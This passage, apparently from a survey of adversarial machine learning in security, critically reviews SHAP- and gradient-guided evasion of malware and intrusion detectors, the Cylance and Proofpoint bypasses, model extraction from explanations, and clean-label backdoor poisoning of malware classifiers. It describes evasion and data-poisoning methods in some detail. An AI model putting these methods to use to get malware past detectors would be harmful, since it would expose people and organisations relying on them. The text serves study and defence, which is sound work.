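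A random ranking is also easy to beat. Most files lack most of the functions that EMBER's features record. With a baseline of zeros, Integrated Gradients assigns zero attribution to every feature whose value is zero, whatever the model has learned. If features are ranked by attribution size, any two models will place the same absent features at the bottom, which alone raises the correlation between their rankings. A stricter test would have compared only the features present in a file, or only the few that an attacker can change.

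### How much the ranking helped

Rosenberg and colleagues ran the attack on all 97,570 malicious test files that the target had caught. The table gives the share of files they disguised, followed by the average number of features they changed.

| Order of changes | Same files and features | Different files | Different files and features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 37.71% / 3.46 | 34.63% / 3.83 | 34.19% / 3.88 |
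| SHAP | 37.66% / 3.47 | 35.06% / 3.79 | 34.42% / 3.87 |
| Random | 36.36% / 4.10 | 11.54% / 3.63 | 0.11% / 7.91 |

In the first column, attributions made little difference to the attack. Choosing features at random disguised 1.35 percentage points fewer files and needed about 0.6 more changes per file. This makes sense if the attacker can try most of a short list of safe changes, because the order then affects how soon the attack succeeds more than whether it succeeds.

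The other two columns show a large advantage for attributions, but the random results are hard to explain. A random order doesn't depend on the files used to train the substitute, so changing those files shouldn't reduce random selection's success from 36% to 12%. The target was also now trained on half as many files, but the guided attacks on it lost only about 3 points. Rosenberg and colleagues don't say whether they averaged over several random orders or used just one. A single unlucky order could put the few useful features last, and an attack limited to a certain number of changes might then never reach them.

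SHAP did no better than the gradient-based attributions. Rosenberg and colleagues leave a comparison with a conventional gradient-based attack to future work. Another useful comparison would have been an attack that tries each permitted change on the substitute model and measures how far the score falls, without computing attributions. If that worked equally well, the attack would depend on having a good substitute, and explanations would add little.

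### The comparison with an earlier attack

Rosenberg and colleagues report that their attack was 37% effective, compared with less than 25% for an earlier attack "on the same dataset and using the same attacked classifier". *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Kharkar and colleagues, 2018) describes the earlier attack, a program that learned by trial and error which changes to a file got it past a detector, using only the detector's verdicts.

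The published experiments differ in both respects. Anderson and colleagues also attacked boosted decision trees, but their model was trained on 100,000 files, and they tested on four sets of 200 malicious files from other collections. The figure of less than 25% appears to refer to their best result, 24%. Rosenberg and colleagues give no details of any rerun of the earlier attack on their own target. Their 37% is also for an attacker who has the target's training files and features. For an attacker with less knowledge, the figure is about 34%.

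The earlier study is more useful because it includes a random baseline. Each attack could make up to ten changes, and the table shows the share of files that evaded the detector.

| Malware | Learned choice of changes | Random changes |
|---|---|---|
| General collection | 24% | 23% |
| Ransomware | 12% | 9% |
| Virut (a virus) | 10% | 9% |
| BrowseFox (adware) | 19% | 18% |

Each row covers at most 200 files, so a difference of one percentage point is at most two files. Anderson and colleagues also uploaded altered files to VirusTotal. For the general collection, the median number of scanners that flagged a file fell from 54 of 65 to 26 after learned changes, and to 16 after random ones. They caution that these scanners don't represent the vendors' full products. An attack can therefore look effective even when its method of choosing changes contributes almost nothing, and a comparison with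 random changes on the same detector is needed to detect this.

Anderson and colleagues also ran ten of their disguised files, and only eight still worked. They had expected every change to leave the files working, and Rosenberg and colleagues later expected the same of their own changes.

### Why an important feature may be useless to an attacker

A feature with a high attribution helps an attacker only if they can change it without disturbing other features too much, and if the change brings the score below the threshold. Suppose a file scores 1.0 above the threshold, and its top three features have attributions of 2.0, 1.2 and 0.8. The attacker can't change the first because it records a Windows function that the malware needs. Changing the second lowers the score by 1.2, but also alters another feature, which raises the score by 0.6. The attacker can change the third freely, but its best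 available value lowers the score by only 0.7. Neither change alone brings the score below the threshold.

EMBER has many features of the first kind. More than half of its features (1,280 of 2,381) record the libraries and functions a program imports. An attacker can add an import, but can't remove one that the program uses. So Rosenberg and colleagues had a person who knows the file format decide which features were safe to change, and used the attributions only to rank those features.

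A test on network traffic shows how far importance and usefulness can diverge. Mangiacapre, Nascita and colleagues, in *When Explanations Help Attackers*, trained a research intrusion detector on six properties of each of the first ten packets in a connection, which makes 60 features. They computed SHAP values on the detector itself and ranked the features. The direction of the packets accounted for 11% to 27% of the total attribution, depending on the type of attack, yet changing it never got a malicious connection past the detector. The packets' control flags had only marginal importance, about 6% at most, but changing them in certain packets worked every time it was tried. (Each feature came up only about five times at most, on average, so these rates are rough.)

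An attribution describes the effect of a feature's current value, but an attacker needs to know what would happen at a different value. In this detector, the most important feature was a counter in the fourth packet that limits how far the packet can travel. To change the verdict, Mangiacapre and colleagues had to raise this counter well beyond the value most common in benign traffic. SHAP had identified the right feature, but they found the value by searching.

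Changing that one counter disguised 94 of 100 malicious connections, while changing randomly selected features disguised 54 of 100. However, the two tests used different connections and unequal effort. The guided attack tried a feature's permitted values in turn until the verdict changed, while the random attack apparently made one change to each of up to three features.

By a rough calculation, three random picks out of 60 features would succeed about 54% of the time if 14 of the features were exploitable, and the published success rates for individual features add up to nearly the same number. Under that assumption, ten random picks would succeed about 95% of the time. SHAP would then have saved the attacker several attempts, which matters if each attempt risks discovery, but the detector would have been vulnerable without it.

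Gradient-based attacks also make changes that don't help the attacker, so attributions could in principle improve them. In *Explanation-Guided Diagnosis of Machine Learning Evasion Attacks*, Amich and Eshete (2021) computed attributions for inputs altered by successful attacks on malware and image classifiers. On average across models, 36% of the changed features still counted towards the correct label. Amich and Eshete propose using attributions to direct such attacks, but they worked only with feature values and didn't build altered programs.

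### A botnet detector that depended on packet length

*Adversarial Explainability* (Alani, Mashatan and Miri, 2023) reports the most striking success rate for an attack guided by SHAP. The attack targeted a detector for botnet traffic from devices such as smart cameras. A botnet is a network of infected devices that a criminal controls remotely. The researchers rebuilt an earlier research system as boosted decision trees with seven features, all taken from a single packet. The rebuilt detector was 99.77% accurate on test data, with a false-positive rate of 0.21%.

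Alani and colleagues computed SHAP values for all 919,920 packets in the dataset. Frame length, the length of the packet as sent, had the largest average attribution, 3.43, and the next feature had 2.02. They then found the benign packet in which frame length counted most strongly towards a benign verdict, and copied its length to all 228,251 malicious packets. The detector missed all of them. Its accuracy on the whole dataset was still 75%, because three-quarters of the packets were benign.

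The paper describes the attack as black-box, but the attack used far more than queries to the detector. The chosen version of SHAP reads the structure of the trees, so the attacker must have the model. The attack also used the detector's dataset, including its training packets and the labels that show which packets are benign. An attacker with all this could try different values for each of seven features.

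The study has no random or gradient-based baseline on the same detector. Alani and colleagues compare their 100% success rate with rates from other papers, which attacked different detectors on different data. One of those attacks moved eight features towards their average benign values, without using explanations, and succeeded 78% to 95% of the time. A similar approach might have worked here. Alani and colleagues point out that botnet packets tend to be short, so an attacker could have guessed, without computing SHAP values, that longer packets look more benign. The paper also cites earlier work in which changing as few as five random features significantly reduced an intrusion detector's accuracy.

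The experiment changed numbers in a table and didn't send any packets. The paper suggests that an attacker could lengthen a packet with padding, but padding can't shorten a packet that is already longer than the chosen value. Padding inside the packet would also change the detector's second length feature, which is taken from the packet's own header, and the experiment left that feature unchanged. SHAP gave this second feature the lowest attribution of the seven, 0.28, although it measures almost the same thing as the first. The trees may rely on either feature when two are this similar, so a low attribution doesn't mean that an attacker can ignore the feature.

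Alani and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can't change every feature. The destination port, for example, is usually determined by the service under attack, and they suggest moving on to the next most important feature in such cases. In *Building Detection-Resistant Reconnaissance Attacks Based on Adversarial Explainability* (2024), Alani, Mashatan and Miri later applied the approach to scans for vulnerable devices and reported a success rate above 95% from changing one feature.

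The 100% result is better evidence that the detector was fragile than that SHAP is powerful. A model that relies on one feature that the sender controls is easy to evade, however the attacker finds the weakness. A defender could have used the same SHAP ranking to find the problem before deploying the detector.

### The claim that explainable detectors are more vulnerable

To show that interpretable detectors are easier to evade, researchers would have to attack an interpretable detector and an opaque one with the same features and false-positive rate. Rosenberg and colleagues attacked only one type of model, which was not interpretable. The Android study described earlier compared several models on the same features and found the interpretable Sec-SVM harder to evade than the opaque SVM with an RBF kernel.

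Rosenberg and colleagues direct their warning at the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's call for models that people can interpret. In the paper they cite, Rudin asks researchers to stop explaining black-box models in high-stakes decisions and to build interpretable ones instead. The attack applied post-hoc explanations to a black-box network, which is the practice Rudin advised against, so it has little bearing on the models she recommends.

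Their results also suggest that disclosing the target's explanations would have helped this attacker little, because the substitute's ranking was almost identical to the target's in the first column of the correlation table. The attacker with the least knowledge also did only about 3.5 points worse than the one with the most. If explanations transfer as well as Rosenberg and colleagues report, keeping them secret offers little protection against anyone who can train a decent substitute.

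Others have nevertheless stated the trade-off as an established fact. In the abstract of their survey *A Comprehensive Analysis of Explainable AI for Malware Hunting*, Saqib, Mahdavifar and colleagues (2023) write that explainable malware detectors "make an AI-based model more vulnerable to adversarial attacks". To show that attackers can use explanations, they mainly cite the work of Rosenberg and colleagues and a study led by Aditya Kuppa, in which an attacker used a system's explanations to manipulate both the classifier's output and the explanation. They also cite attacks that make LIME or SHAP produce false explanations. Those attacks can mislead an analyst, but they don't show that adding explanations makes malware harder to catch.

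Saqib and colleagues add that detectors with feature-based explanations are particularly exposed to attacks that insert misleading features. But the insertion attacks they list also worked against detectors without explanations, because the weakness comes from the features rather than the explanations. Saqib and colleagues also warn that some published detectors reveal too much, such as the system calls that most influenced a decision. The concern is reasonable, but they cite no attack that used such information.

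Li and Gadyatskaya (2024), in *Position*, are more cautious, warning that explanations "inadvertently create new vulnerabilities" when people add them to malware detection systems. They cite experiments by Kuppa and Nhien-An Le-Khac that used counterfactual explanations on 30,120 malware samples. A counterfactual explanation describes how an input would have to differ to get another verdict, so for malware it comes close to telling the attacker what to change. Disclosing it could plausibly help the attacker more than disclosing a ranking. Li and Gadyatskaya also cite two studies in which explanations guided changes that made malware classifiers perform worse, including one that used SHAP to help poison the training data.

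These studies show that attackers can use explanations. To measure how much harm disclosing them does, researchers would need to test the same attacker on the same detector with the same number of queries, once with explanations and once without. The difference would probably be largest for an attacker who has few labelled files and little knowledge of the detector's features, and who would otherwise have to copy the detector using only its predictions.

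## Cylance and Proofpoint: two commercial detectors studied from outside

In 2019, researchers reported ways around parts of two commercial security products, Cylance's antivirus software and Proofpoint's email filter. Neither company published explanations of its detector's decisions, but outsiders could work out what the detectors relied on from other information the products exposed. The incidents therefore give some idea of how much keeping a deployed model secret protects a vendor. Nobody has tested how much more an attacker would learn from published explanations of products like these, so that question is still mostly theoretical.

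### What Skylight learned about Cylance

BlackBerry owned Cylance, which sold CylancePROTECT to businesses and SmartAV to home users. On 18 July 2019, the Australian security company Skylight Cyber announced what it called a universal bypass. Loeb (2019) reported in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'* that Skylight had not told Cylance beforehand.

According to Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019), Cylance's model came with the product, so the researchers could study it on their own computers. They read Cylance's patent applications and watched how the product scored different files. They found a neural network that used about 7,000 features and gave each file a score from −1,000 (most malicious) to 1,000 (most benign). Many of the features depended on text strings in the file, and the model had a strong bias towards strings from one computer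 game. Adding these strings to malware could make it look benign, the kind of attack Microsoft expected its monotone models to stop.

The product also had a second mechanism that could override the network's decision for a few dozen families of programs. Skylight guessed that Cylance had added it to correct the network's mistakes, and that later retraining had biased the network itself towards the exempted programs. If so, an attempt to improve accuracy made the detector easier to evade.

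In Skylight's tests the network's own score changed, in one case from −852 to 999. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, instead attributes the bypass to the override, but Skylight considered imitating an exempted program and judged that this was unlikely to work. The cause matters for the repair, because removing the exemptions would not have fixed a bias in the network.

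### How well the bypass worked, and what Cylance fixed

Skylight reported that the bypass worked on all ten files in a test of the most common malware of May 2019. In a larger test of 384 malicious files, the best version of the bypass got 340 (88.54%) classified as benign. The CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), the public vulnerability record, puts the reported success rate at about 85% and adds that the bypass succeeded 50% of the time in Cylance's own tests. It gives no details of Cylance's tests to explain the gap, but concludes that an attacker would need little effort at either rate.

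BlackBerry (2019) disputed that the bypass was universal, saying that it affected one of the product's anti-malware components in certain circumstances. CylancePROTECT also had defences that monitored memory and controlled scripts. Skylight had run some of its altered files on machines protected by Cylance, and nothing blocked them. That partly answers BlackBerry's objection, but the 88.54% figure covers the classifier's verdicts, and a smaller share of the files might have got past the whole product.

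BlackBerry added checks for tampering to the program that extracts features, adjusted the model to detect when certain features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. The last two changes resemble Sec-SVM's limits on weights and the feature selection of Incer and colleagues, both of which somewhat reduced detection of unaltered malware. BlackBerry didn't say whether its changes did the same, so the case can't be used to measure the trade-off between robustness and accuracy in a product.

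Cylance deployed the patch on 21 July, three days after the announcement, and told CERT it had fully fixed the problem. CERT expected the patch to stop the particular strings Skylight had used and make similar attacks harder to find, but thought the remaining features "almost certainly provide adequate freedom for tampering." CERT based this judgment on attacks against neural networks in other fields, such as face recognition, and acknowledged that it knew of no public evidence on whether file structure makes such attacks harder.

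In September, BlackBerry's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019) reported that the testing company SE Labs had altered common malware with Skylight's technique and others, and that the updated model had detected every variation. BlackBerry had requested the test, and its post doesn't give the number of files or the false-positive rate. Without that rate, readers can't rule out that the model had simply become stricter with every file. On 7 September, Skylight wrote that the bypass still worked on the home edition and that the company had been unable to check the business edition.

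### Proofpoint's scores in email headers

Proofpoint Email Protection filters email for organisations. PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion* attributes the research on it to the company Silent Break Security, and AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, lists a 2019 conference talk on it. The researchers didn't have Proofpoint's model but, as MITRE describes, the product wrote its models' scores into the headers of the emails it processed. The researchers sent many emails, collected the scores and trained a substitute model to predict one of them from the words in a message. They used the substitute to find which words raised or lowered the score, then wrote malicious emails that the real system scored as safer.

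MITRE concludes that the researchers bypassed the system, but its account of the steps doesn't include a success rate or the number of emails. NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), the official vulnerability record, confirms only that an attacker could use the method to write emails with better scores, and describes delivering malicious email as the goal.

Proofpoint wrote in its *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) that the score came from an intermediate step in one spam engine, and that the product didn't use it directly to block spam or use it at all to detect malware. Most customers also had a newer engine that updated its model in real time and separately for each recipient, which would make a copy trained on old scores less useful. Proofpoint rated the severity as low, at 3.7 out of 10. An intermediate score can still help an attacker if it usually moves with the final decision, but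 without a delivery rate we can't tell how much it helped here.

Proofpoint recommended changes to customers' settings and did not mention a patch to the model. Its main advice was to reject messages to nonexistent recipients, because another mail server might otherwise return them to the sender with the scores still in the header. Customers could also stop adding the header. Proofpoint said customers mainly used the header to see how the filter had scored a message, and that removing it wouldn't make the filter less effective. The header, meant to make the product more transparent to customers, had therefore also shown the scores to people sending them email.

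### How much secrecy protected the models

Cylance kept its model secret only by not publishing it. A vendor can hide more by keeping the model on its own servers, but MITRE also describes an attack on an antivirus model that Kaspersky ran in its cloud. The product's feature extractor still ran on the user's computer, where researchers could study it. They labeled a collection of files with the product's verdicts, trained a substitute model on them and altered malware to evade the substitute. Most of the altered files also evaded Kaspersky's model.

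| Product | What the researchers could observe | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Cylance | The model, its features and its scores | 88.54% of 384 malicious files classified as benign |
| Proofpoint | Scores in email headers | Better scores for malicious emails, no rate given |
| Kaspersky | The feature extraction and the verdicts | Most altered files evaded the model |

All three attacks succeeded, and researchers seldom publish failed attempts, so the table is weak evidence of how often secrecy works. Skylight was confident that its approach would work on other vendors' products, but its post describes tests only on Cylance's. Secrecy still seems to have made these attacks harder, since Skylight had to analyse a complicated program and the other two teams had to collect data and train a substitute model. A vendor that runs its model in the cloud, as Microsoft did with its monotone models,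 can also watch attackers' test submissions.

Secrecy can also delay people who would find a weakness and report it. Cylance's model was biased towards a game's strings before Skylight published its findings, and an attacker who had found the bias first would have had good reason not to disclose it.

### What an attacker can learn from verdicts alone

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, worked out what an attacker can learn about a linear filter that returns only verdicts. Their attacker starts with one input that the filter flags and one that it accepts, and may then submit any others. The aim is to get an input accepted at the lowest cost, which can be much easier than copying the filter. If $x^a$ is the message a spammer would most like to send, the cost of sending $x$ instead is

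$$a(x)=\sum_i a_i\,|x_i-x_i^a|,\qquad a_i>0 .$$

The number $a_i$ is the cost of changing feature $i$ by one unit. For example, removing the product's name from an advertisement would cost the spammer more than removing most other words.

Lowd and Meek proved that when features can take any value, the attacker can estimate every weight to any precision, up to a common scale factor that doesn't affect the verdicts. The attacker finds an input close to the filter's boundary and measures how far each feature has to move before the verdict changes. The larger the weight, the smaller the move. The number of queries per feature grows only with the logarithm of the precision required, so the attack is practical even when there are many weights. The easiest way past the filter is then to change only the feature with the largest ratio $|w_i|/a_i$.

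Yes-or-no features, such as Drebin's, are harder to learn about. Lowd and Meek showed that even deciding whether a given feature can ever change the verdict is NP-complete, which means nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. But if all changes count equally, a filter that is hard to copy can still be easy to evade, because an attacker needs only a manageable number of queries to find an accepted input with at most twice the minimum number of changes.

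These proofs assume that the attacker knows the features and can create an input with any combination of them. Lowd and Meek acknowledge that this is an idealisation. The assumption is a reasonable approximation for the words in an email but much less so for Windows programs, where changing one feature often changes others.

### What explanations add

Milli and colleagues, in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (2018), asked how much faster an attacker can copy a model that also returns gradients, the simplest form of attribution. The linear case needs very little mathematics. Take a detector with two features that flags an input when

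$$f(x)=2x_1-x_2-1$$

is above zero. An attacker who sees only scores can submit $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. The scores are −1, 1 and −2, and subtracting the first from the other two gives the weights, 2 and −1. For a detector with $d$ features, this takes $d+1$ queries. If the detector returns its gradient as an explanation, one query is enough for all the weights, because

$$\nabla f(x)=w=(2,-1)$$

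for every input. The score of the same input then gives the constant, −1. For a linear model with Drebin's 545,000 features, the attacker would need one query instead of 545,001.

Other attributions reveal the weights more slowly. Gradient\*Input gives the weights of only the features that the file contains. If SHAP treats the features as independent, it gives feature $i$ of a linear model the value $w_i(x_i-\bar x_i)$, where $\bar x_i$ is the feature's average. An attacker who doesn't know the average can still find $w_i$ for a yes-or-no feature by taking its attribution in a file that has it and subtracting its attribution in a file that lacks it. Showing only the ten largest attributions slows the attacker further, though they probably include the features the attacker most wants to know about.

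Milli and colleagues also analysed a neural network with one hidden layer,

$$f(x)=\langle w,\mathrm{ReLU}(Ax)\rangle .$$

The matrix $A$ has $h$ rows, one for each hidden unit, and $d$ columns, one for each feature. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the features, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero. Without gradients, an attacker needs a number of queries at least proportional to $d\times h$. Gradients reduce that number by a factor of roughly $d$, because each gradient contains $d$ numbers, while a score is a single number.

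Cylance's network had 7,000 features and 256 units in its first hidden layer. For a ReLU network with one hidden layer and the same dimensions, $d\times h$ is about 1.8 million, and dividing by 7,000 leaves 256. These figures are only orders of magnitude, and the theorem doesn't cover Cylance's network, which had a second hidden layer and used activation functions other than ReLU. Milli and colleagues also propose a practical method that trains a copy to match the observed gradients and doesn't depend on the target's design.

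Counterfactual explanations can reveal as much as gradients. Kuppa and Le-Khac proposed using them to copy security classifiers in *Adversarial XAI Methods in Cybersecurity* (2021), where the attacker can only query the target. A linear detector again makes the reason clear. If the explanation is the nearest point $x'$ on the decision boundary, then

$$x'=x-\frac{f(x)}{\|w\|^2}\,w .$$

In the two-feature example, the input $(3,0)$ has a score of 5, and the nearest point on the boundary is $(1,1)$. Moving there lowers the first feature by 2 and raises the second by 1, so the weights are in the ratio 2 to −1. Because $(1,1)$ lies on the boundary, the attacker can also work out the constant. The attacker can therefore recover the whole decision rule from a single counterfactual, even if the detector never shows a score.

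A counterfactual that minimizes the sum of the changes would instead be $(0.5,0)$. It reveals less about the model because the second feature doesn't change. But when both features are equally hard to change, it is also the easiest disguise, which is what the attacker in Lowd and Meek's theory was looking for. An attacker who receives this explanation therefore hardly needs to copy the detector.

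### Who should see an explanation

How an explanation affects security depends on what its readers could already find out. Skylight had Cylance's model, so explanations from Cylance would have saved it some work without giving it access to anything new. The Proofpoint and Kaspersky researchers did not have the models they studied, so explanations of those models would have given them much more information.

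A vendor or security team can reasonably give its own analysts full attributions and counterfactuals, because analysts need them to investigate alerts and already have legitimate access to sensitive information about the detector. The main risk is that explanations unintentionally reach people outside the team, as Proofpoint's scores did. This can happen when an analysis tool copies attributions into a ticket or an email header.

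Customers are a harder case because an attacker can become one. Skylight chose Cylance partly because the product was publicly available. Customers still have good reasons to want an explanation, particularly when a detector blocks a program their business depends on. A description such as "this program encrypted many documents" would help them check the alert without disclosing a weight or how large a change would reverse the verdict. An attacker would still learn which behaviour triggered the alert, but one who has to encrypt documents can't easily stop doing so. A description that named an easily changed string would be riskier, even if it included no numbers.

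People who can submit files anonymously should get the least detail. A public scanning service gives an attacker many chances to test altered files, and an exact attribution or counterfactual would make each test more informative. The operator can limit the number of queries, but an attacker may use several accounts. Returning only a verdict is safer, though Lowd and Meek's work and the attack on Kaspersky suggest that it isn't safe by itself. The developer of a wrongly blocked program could instead ask for a review, in which an analyst checks the developer's identity and explains the decision.

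European law doesn't generally force vendors to go further. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output. Its list of high-risk uses doesn't include malware detection or spam filtering. The closest entry covers safety components of critical digital infrastructure, and recital 55 excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. Article 50 imposes other transparency duties, on systems such as chatbots and generators of synthetic media. A product that also monitored employees' behaviour could count as high-risk, but the vendor would still owe interpretable output to the employer using it, not to anyone who sent it a file.

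## Poisoning a malware detector's training data with the help of SHAP

An attacker who poisons a detector's training data can plant a backdoor once and use it later for many malicious programs. In *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (2020), Severi, Meyer and colleagues used SHAP to plan such attacks on detectors for Windows, PDF and Android files. The security company FireEye sponsored part of the work, but all the targets were research models.

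### Why outsiders can reach the training data

A vendor needs tens to hundreds of millions of labelled files to train a good detector, partly because harmless software is so varied. Many vendors therefore buy files from threat feeds, services that let anyone submit a file for scanning. These services run each file through several antivirus engines and pass on the resulting label. Vendors add smaller collections that their own staff have checked, but checking every file by hand would take far too much expert time. They also have to retrain regularly because malware changes, which gives an attacker repeated opportunities to poison the training data.

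The attacker can submit files but can't choose their labels, so they give a set of harmless programs the same combination of feature values and submit those. Antivirus engines correctly label the programs benign, and a detector trained on them may learn that the combination is a sign of harmless software. When the attacker later puts the same combination into malware, the detector lets it through. Researchers call this a clean-label attack because every label in the training data is correct.

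### How SHAP stands in for the model's weights

The attacker has to choose the pattern's features and their values. Decision trees and neural networks have no list of weights like Drebin's to guide that choice, so Severi and colleagues added up each feature's SHAP attributions over many files. In this invented example, positive attributions count towards malware and negative ones towards benign.

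| | File 1 | File 2 | File 3 | File 4 | Sum | Sum, signs ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 2 | −2 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 6 |
| Feature B | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −4 | 4 |

Feature A has more influence overall, but whether it counts towards benign or malicious depends on the file. Feature B has less influence and always counts towards benign. An attacker would prefer A for its greater influence, or B to make the pattern resemble benign software.

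The choice of values involves the same conflict. In what Severi and colleagues call independent selection, the attacker picks each value separately, favouring values that are rare or that the model treats as weak evidence either way. Other files then do little to counter the poisoned files' effect on what the model learns. But after three or four features, no ordinary file shares the combination, so the poisoned files stand out. In combined selection, the attacker uses only combinations found in real harmless files. Even with 32 features, hundreds or thousands of ordinary files share the combination, which makes the poisoned ones hard to pick out.

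The attacker can do all of this without access to the target model's internals, either by computing SHAP values on a substitute model or by using Kernel SHAP, which needs only the target's outputs. However, all the attacks assume that the attacker knows which features the detector uses.

### A backdoor that barely changes clean accuracy

Severi and colleagues first let the attacker change any of EMBER's features, even to values that no working program could have. They attacked EMBER's baseline model, a set of decision trees trained on 600,000 files. The table shows the evasion rate, which is the share of previously detected malware that got past the poisoned detector once it carried the pattern. Each cell gives the percentage for independent selection, then for combined selection.

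| Features in the pattern | 0.25% of files poisoned | 0.5% | 1% | 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 34.1 / 36.7 | 44.1 / 39.3 | 59.7 / 45.7 | 79.9 / 59.8 |
| 8 | 69.1 / 50.5 | 89.9 / 62.7 | 97.2 / 76.3 | 100.0 / 82.2 |
| 16 | 97.5 / 99.2 | 99.0 / 99.3 | 100.0 / 99.9 | 100.0 / 100.0 |

With eight features, blending in cost the attacker roughly 18 to 27 percentage points. With sixteen, it cost almost nothing.

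In all the independent-selection runs in the table, clean accuracy stayed between 98.59% and 98.64%, close to the 98.6% implied by the unpoisoned detector's published error rates. The false-positive rate rose from 1.12% to at most 1.21%. A vendor who saw these figures after a routine update would have no reason to investigate. Ordinary testing misses the backdoor because the test files don't contain the pattern.

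The table may overstate how much of the evasion comes from poisoning. Severi and colleagues report how much marked malware got past the poisoned detector, but not how much would have got past a clean one. A pattern built from features that the detector associates with benign files could get malware past a clean detector too, as in the SHAP-guided evasion attacks described earlier. *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* (Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) reports that this happened with one pattern for a network-traffic detector.

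Against a neural network trained on EMBER's features, the attacker also gained much more from marking more features than from poisoning more files. With 16 marked features and combined selection, the evasion rate was 88% to 89% whether the attacker poisoned 0.5% or 2% of the files. With independent selection, evasion fell from 79% to 46% as the poisoned share rose. Increasing the number of marked features to 128 let almost all the marked malware through.

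### Patterns that real files can carry

An attacker can't easily set EMBER's hashed features to chosen values, which leaves 35 features, of which 17 can be changed without disturbing the others. For PDFs, Severi and colleagues used 10,000 files and 30 features that an existing editing tool could change. For Android, they used the Drebin data and only added hardware requests and permissions to an app's manifest.

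| File type and model | Selection | Features | Share poisoned | Evasion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows, decision trees | Independent | 17 | 1% | 41–44% |
| Windows, decision trees | Combined | 17 | 1% | 17% |
| PDF, random forest | Combined | 30 | 1.5% | 79% |
| Android, linear SVM | Combined | 30 | 2% | 57% |

With so few features available on Windows, concealment reduced the attack's effect by more than half. The PDF and Android results can't be compared directly with the Windows results because the pattern size and the share of poisoned data also differ.

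Hiding the model gave little protection. Against the tree-based Windows detector, an attacker who computed SHAP values on a substitute model reached an average evasion rate of 45%, and one who could only query the target reached 55%. The second attacker apparently did better than the attacker in the table who had the model, but these figures come from different experiments and the difference may be chance. A much weaker attacker, who had a substitute model and a fifth of the training data and used combined selection, lowered detection of marked malware by about 11% when poisoning 1% of the files and 40% when poisoning 4%.

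Severi and colleagues also built a tool that adds the pattern to real Windows programs and ran the results in a sandbox, an isolated test environment. With the pattern for the decision trees, the tool failed on 25 of 100 harmless programs, mostly because the files were already larger than the pattern allowed. The other 75 still looked benign, and two antivirus products left their labels unchanged. Of 100 malicious files, 93 behaved maliciously before the pattern was added, but only 47 both accepted it and still behaved maliciously. An attacker can choose which files to use, but the evasion rates above don't include this loss.

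### Filters that remove ordinary files instead

The obvious defence is to remove poisoned files before training. Severi and colleagues tried three filters, each using the 32 most important features. The first grouped the files into dense clusters and discarded those whose fit to their cluster was suspicious. The second, spectral signatures, found the direction in which the data varied most and removed the 15% of benign files furthest along it. The third, an isolation forest, flagged files that a few random splits could separate from the rest. The table shows the results for the tree-based Windows detector, with 6,000 poisoned files in the training data.

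| Filter | Poisoned files removed, rare values | Benign files removed | Poisoned files removed, combined selection | Benign files removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering | 3,825 | 102,251 | 1,607 | 115,282 |
| Spectral signatures | 962 | 45,000 | 328 | 45,000 |
| Isolation forest | 6,000 | 11,184 | 204 | 8,927 |

The isolation forest found every file poisoned with rare values, and the retrained detector then caught 99% of the marked malware. Against combined selection, the forest removed 3.4% of the poisoned files and about 3% of all benign files, hardly better than deleting files at random. The other two filters removed a smaller share of the poisoned files than of the benign ones. An attacker who expects an isolation forest would therefore do better with combined selection, which is the weaker pattern but evades detection 17% of the time, than with rare values.

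A vendor can also examine the finished model. *Jigsaw Puzzle* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) tested MNTD on backdoors made with combined selection. MNTD trains thousands of models, half of them with random backdoors, and then trains a classifier to tell the two groups apart by their responses to chosen inputs. It distinguished poisoned EMBER detectors from clean ones with an area under the ROC curve of 0.919, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. However, the attacker had poisoned 4% of the data, and a smaller share might have been harder to detect. MNTD also doesn't identify the poisoned files.

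### A backdoor for one malware family

Yang and colleagues reasoned that malware authors have little incentive to protect anyone else's malware. Their Jigsaw Puzzle attack plants a pattern that works only in combination with traits the attacker's own programs already share. It uses an optimisation program, not SHAP, to look for a small pattern that makes the chosen malware family look benign while the detector still recognises other malware that carries it.

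They tested the attack on a research neural network with Drebin-style features, using 149,534 Android apps. They poisoned only 0.1% of the training data. The table shows evasion rates, in per cent, for five of the ten families they tried.

| Protected family | Evasion, protected family | Evasion, other malware with the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Mobisec | 97.9 | 23.4 |
| Tencentprotect | 95.4 | 50.0 |
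| Leadbolt | 92.7 | 8.7 |
| Cussul | 91.6 | 66.3 |
| Airpush | 74.2 | 12.3 |

The F1 score on unmarked apps stayed between 0.923 and 0.928, compared with 0.926 for the clean model. The backdoor was much less selective for Cussul and Tencentprotect, because these families closely resemble other malware. The MNTD defence had an area under the curve of 0.52 to 0.55 on backdoors protecting the three families tested, little better than guessing, but reached 0.96 on a backdoor that protected all malware. Three other defences also failed.

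The attacker gains concealment but gets a narrower backdoor. Part of the advantage over the earlier attack may come from poisoning less of the training data, only 0.1% to 0.2% for these models. The attack also worked in real code. Yang and colleagues used pieces of benign apps, as in the transplant attack by Pierazzi and colleagues, and reached evasion rates of 79% to 93% for three malware families.

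Training the detector on correctly labelled older samples of the protected family didn't stop the attack. Evasion stayed at 88% or more when two-thirds of the family's samples were included. A defender could search for a backdoor one family at a time, but Yang and colleagues point out that an attacker could split a family into smaller groups and give each its own pattern.

### Choosing which harmless files to poison

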